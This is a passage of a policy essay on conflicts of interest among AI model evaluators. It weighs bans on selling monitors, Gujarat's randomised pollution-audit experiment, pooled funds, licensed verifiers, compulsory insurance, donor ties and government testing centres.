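The clearest benefit of cardiologists' expertise appeared in bypass surgery, which cardiologists do not perform. This suggests that experience of treating patients can improve a diagnosis even when the expert does not sell the treatment that follows, so a rule against selling need not waste that experience. A person who spent five years building monitors would still know their weaknesses after joining an evaluator that sells none.

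Combining the roles also had drawbacks. The same study found higher spending and, like Heebsh's, weak evidence that patients treated without surgery did worse. If the pattern is real, the AI equivalent would be an evaluator that examines monitoring carefully and gives less attention to risks that no monitor can reduce.

Cardiology does not fully answer the objection, because interventional cardiologists keep their skills by treating patients every week. Knowledge of AI defences may go out of date even faster, so an evaluator that stopped building them might be noticeably worse within a year or two. It could keep up without selling a monitor to the company it is assessing, either by building defences for research and publishing them or by helping developers repair weaknesses for a fee agreed before the test. Brundage and colleagues suggest that evaluators lacking some expertise could subcontract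 the work or form a consortium, although a vendor brought in this way would need to follow the same conflict rules.

Some of the scarcity also results from how developers share access. Evaluators can gain experience testing unreleased models only if developers let them. The Frontier Model Forum is right that few organisations are ready to do this work, but its members decide who gets the practice. A developer that invited two new evaluators each year, alongside an established one, would gradually weaken the objection.

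For now, barring evaluators from selling mitigations only to developers they assess would preserve more expertise than barring them from selling any. Suppose ten organisations can test frontier models and four of them also sell monitors. Under the general ban, all four might choose the product business, leaving only six evaluators. Under the narrower ban, all ten could continue, and a developer that bought a monitor from one of them would still have nine to choose from. The Digital Services Act works roughly like this, and Medicare's sleep-test rule applies the same idea to individual patients.

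The narrower ban would still let an evaluator sell to the developer's customers, many of whom will have read its report. Preventing those sales would mean barring the evaluator from selling monitors to anyone who uses a model it has tested. A small specialist might lose only a few customers under that rule, but Apollo has tested models from all the major labs, so the rule would shut it out of most of the market and amount to a general ban.

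## Who should choose and pay the evaluator?

Evaluators barred from selling mitigations would still depend on the developers they assess, because the developer would choose the evaluator, pay the fee and decide what the evaluator may see. In the earlier worked example, a ban on sales made leniency profitable because the developer could still refuse to renew the contract.

Working for free removes only part of the pressure on an evaluator to please the developer, because the evaluator still needs the developer's permission to test the next model. Brundage and colleagues note that other fields reduce this pressure with compulsory audits, standard contract terms and a regulator.

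### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an evaluator comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required many polluting plants to commission a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollution in the plant's smoke and wastewater, and reports to the plant and the regulator.

Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit that typically cost around 40,000 rupees to do properly, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

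Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's regulator. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to it for two years. It changed four things:

1. The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
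3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings best matched the repeats earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the engineers also rechecked some plants that still hired their own auditors. Those auditors did not know that anyone would check.

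| | Plant chooses and pays | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Smoke-particle readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Smoke-particle readings that rechecks put just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

Auditors hired by the plants seem to have invented many readings "just below" the limit, meaning between 75% and 100% of it. These readings made a plant look legal without looking suspiciously clean. The new system greatly reduced false reporting but did not end it.

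Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year. They reported more pollution at plants the researchers had assigned them to than at plants that had hired them, so the improvement was not simply due to better auditors joining the new system.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as a 28% reduction. Water pollution fell clearly, but the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The size of the effect is uncertain because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations, though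 Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings were genuine.

The researchers tested the changes largely as a package, so the experiment doesn't show what random assignment would achieve alone. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but this comparison was not randomised. The changes probably also depend on each other. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would keep winning work even if some audits were rechecked.

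In 2015 Gujarat began assigning environmental auditors to plants at random across the state. According to J-PAL, software now picks the auditor, so neither the plant nor the regulator can, and the plant pays a fixed amount. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* reports that India's 2025 national audit rules also provide for random assignment.

The Gujarat experiment is a useful guide for AI, but measuring smoke is much easier than judging how dangerous a model is. Competent evaluators may disagree about what an attacker could do with a model, even though competent teams should get similar readings from the same chimney. Gujarat's regulator was also powerful. In the year before the experiment, about one plant in ten had its water or electricity cut off, so an accurate report could have serious consequences for a plant. An accurate report on an AI model will have less effect if nobody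 can penalise the developer.

### Pooled funds and public assignment

The proposals for AI differ mainly in who would choose the evaluator and who would pay.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Auditee pays | Developer | Developer |
| Pooled fund | The fund | Developers jointly |
| Public assignment | A public body | Developer at a fixed rate, or a pool |
| Licensed verifiers | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer |
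| Compulsory insurance | Insurer | Insurer, out of the developer's premium |
| Philanthropy | Usually evaluator and developer, by agreement | Donors |
| Government evaluator | Government | Taxpayers |

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a pooled fund. Each large developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million at 2025 levels. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, and those who work with a single company would have to rotate. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society.

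Even the smallest contribution would matter in such a small field. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, wants $13 million to employ 14 people for two years. At that rate, $10 million would pay for about 20 people for a year.

The main weakness is that developers could influence a fund that depends on their contributions. Koivula and Tlaie want the developers' own Frontier Model Forum to bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding. A developer that disliked a report could threaten to leave. A compulsory levy would remove that threat but would require a law. The Gujarat experiment can't show how well a fund resists such pressure, because the researchers raised the money themselves.

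A public body could instead assign evaluators to developers, as Gujarat does with auditors. Barahona and colleagues suggested something similar for Chile's vehicle inspections. For AI, Brundage and colleagues list regulator-run funds as one alternative to having the audited company pay, but they recommend only more research because there is so little evidence on any of the alternatives.

Random assignment works best when there are many interchangeable assessors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. AI has far fewer evaluators, and they specialise. Apollo concentrates on deception, for example, and SecureBio on biological risks. A regulator could draw at random from those qualified to test for a particular risk, but if only two qualified, a developer could still try to win over both. Developers would also have to show trade secrets to an evaluator they had not chosen,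 so the regulator would need to set security rules and require access.

Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. The reviewer would not be seeking the developer's business, but it would be competing for the developer's customers, so it would have a reason to exaggerate problems. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some people think the competition is too fierce for this to happen.

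### Licensed verifiers

The proposal with the most political support would have governments license private organisations to check AI developers. In the basic version, described in Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the government sets safety outcomes, licensed organisations compete to verify that AI systems meet them, and developers whose systems pass gain a trusted label and more legal certainty.

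Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets". Jack Clark, her co-author on *Regulatory Markets*, co-founded Anthropic, which such verifiers would assess. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has argued for a similar system, and the nonprofit Fathom turned his version into model legislation. Supporters argue that legislators know much less about AI than developers do, and that fixed rules would soon be out of date. They say private verifiers could keep up with the technology, and competition would give them a reason to improve.

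AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the progress of US legislation on AI verifiers. The FRONTIER Act, which members of the US House introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. A California bill that would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits failed this session. Connecticut has passed a pilot scheme that lets the state approve up to five verifiers. Their certificates will help a developer in court but won't fully protect it.

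Under most of these plans, the developer would still choose and pay its verifier. AI Frontiers compares this to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies that issued securities could shop around for a favourable rating. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two agencies that rated the same companies. Issuers paid one agency and investors paid the other. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

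A government could guard against leniency by revoking lenient verifiers' licences. But regulators in Gujarat and Chile had that power, and many of their assessors were still lenient. In Chile, adding competitors made assessors more lenient.

Fathom partly accepts this point. It wants verification to be compulsory for catastrophic risks, and it concedes that a competitive market works better for voluntary checks than for compulsory ones. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* also acknowledges that the field has no shared definition of independence and that many evaluators have commercial ties to companies they might assess.

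A government could keep the licences but assign the verifiers itself. It could preserve some competition by giving more work to verifiers whose findings are confirmed when someone repeats their tests, much as Gujarat's bonus rewarded accurate auditors.

### Compulsory insurance

AI Frontiers instead proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance. The insurer could hire the evaluator itself, and because it has to pay claims, it would want an accurate assessment rather than one that pleases the developer.

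Insurance may also encourage precautions that individual companies neglect. The Institute for Law and AI gives the example of a fireproof house, which also protects the neighbours. The owner gains nothing from protecting them, but a company that insures most of the street pays fewer claims.

Other proposals involve more than private insurers. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes three tiers, the first of which is compulsory private insurance. Trout (2024) proposes that developers pay a government agency a fee for each large training run, with higher fees for greater risk.

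An insurer's interests still differ from the public's. It profits when premiums exceed claims, so it can make money from a dangerous industry if it charges enough. It may also exaggerate a risk to justify a higher premium, unless the customer can get a better offer elsewhere. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers lacked the means to verify precautions. They could therefore price the risk but do little to reduce it.

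The largest disasters are a particular problem because an insurer's losses are capped. In a hypothetical case, a disaster would cause $100 billion in harm, but the policy pays at most $1 billion. A $20 million safeguard that made the disaster one percentage point less likely would prevent $1 billion in expected harm. It would save the insurer only $10 million in expected payouts, so the insurer would have no financial reason to insist on it.

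Mistakes about rare disasters can also go unnoticed for years. If the true risk is 1% a year, an insurer that ignores it has about a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim. Meanwhile, its lower prices may draw customers away from more careful insurers.

Private insurers may not want to cover AI risks. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit what they pay for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press. A 2026 Fortune article supporting the FRONTIER Act argues that insurers have no trusted outside assessment of catastrophic AI risks. If so, insurance can't replace independent evaluation, because insurers need that evaluation to set sensible prices.

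Insurance could bring back the original conflict of interest. Upstarts Media reported that the AI Underwriting Company was likely to combine insurance with auditing, testing and managed services. Some startup founders it asked were optimistic, but others feared a "new racket". The company's staff have also argued publicly for insurance, in Trout, Dattani and Kvist's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. Compulsory insurance would bring the company customers, though the argument could still be right.

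### Donors and personal ties

Donors can pay for evaluations that no developer would commission, and an evaluator with enough donations does not need fees from developers. But Koivula and Tlaie call philanthropy unpredictable and too small to support the whole field.

Donors can have conflicts of interest too. AVERI's funders include the AI Underwriting Company and current and former employees of frontier AI companies, according to Fortune (2026). Miles Brundage, who founded AVERI after leaving OpenAI, replied that these employees "would love to see more accountability". That may well be true, but some may also own shares whose value depends on what evaluators find. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, allows donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A donor with shares in one developer would gain from a lenient report on that company or a harsh one on its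 rival. Donors who fear a particular catastrophe may also prefer evaluators that keep finding signs of it.

METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers, but critics have pointed to its personal and professional links with them. Curi reports two examples. METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee also left to work at METR.

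A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials also told Curi that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked for developers are well suited to evaluating models. Neither link shows that METR changed a finding.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, describes similar links between evaluators and other organisations. Rajiv Dattani, for example, sits on METR's board, once advised Transluce, and co-founded the AI Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in how people assess AI risk. A rule against taking developers' money would not cover such links.

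AEF-1 does not fully cover personal ties either. Bak-Coleman argues that it leaves out recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and is too lenient about family and friends. He gives the hypothetical example of an evaluator whose sister works for the company being assessed and offers him a job at four times his salary.

Medicare's new rule for hospital accreditors is much stricter and also covers relatives' ties. Applying that rule to AI evaluators would be difficult. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo about 15 to 20, so excluding a few people with conflicts of interest could leave a team without an essential skill. An evaluator could at least keep those people from writing the conclusions, publish the reason, and ask another organisation to repeat the most important tests.

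### Government evaluators

A government institute needs no fees or sales, but it depends on politicians for its budget, its leadership and often its permission to publish.

The US testing centre, renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, shows how this can become a problem. In November 2026 two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026)). A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House.

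Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise the centre's work, or that the centre might soften its findings to please the technology industry. The centre could also be too harsh, since an administration may want bad results for foreign models, as the earlier tests of DeepSeek suggest. Others said that being closer to the president could give the centre more influence and money. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, but said the president had set up a Super Intelligence Force and commissioned a report on risks.

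The reporting line alone does not prove that anyone has altered a finding, but outsiders would struggle to check because the centre has stopped publishing its research. It has also lacked a permanent leader since its last director resigned after a few months. A legal duty to publish results, with exceptions for dangerous details, would make political interference easier to detect. So would a fixed term for the director, since one director lost the job in April within days of being hired.
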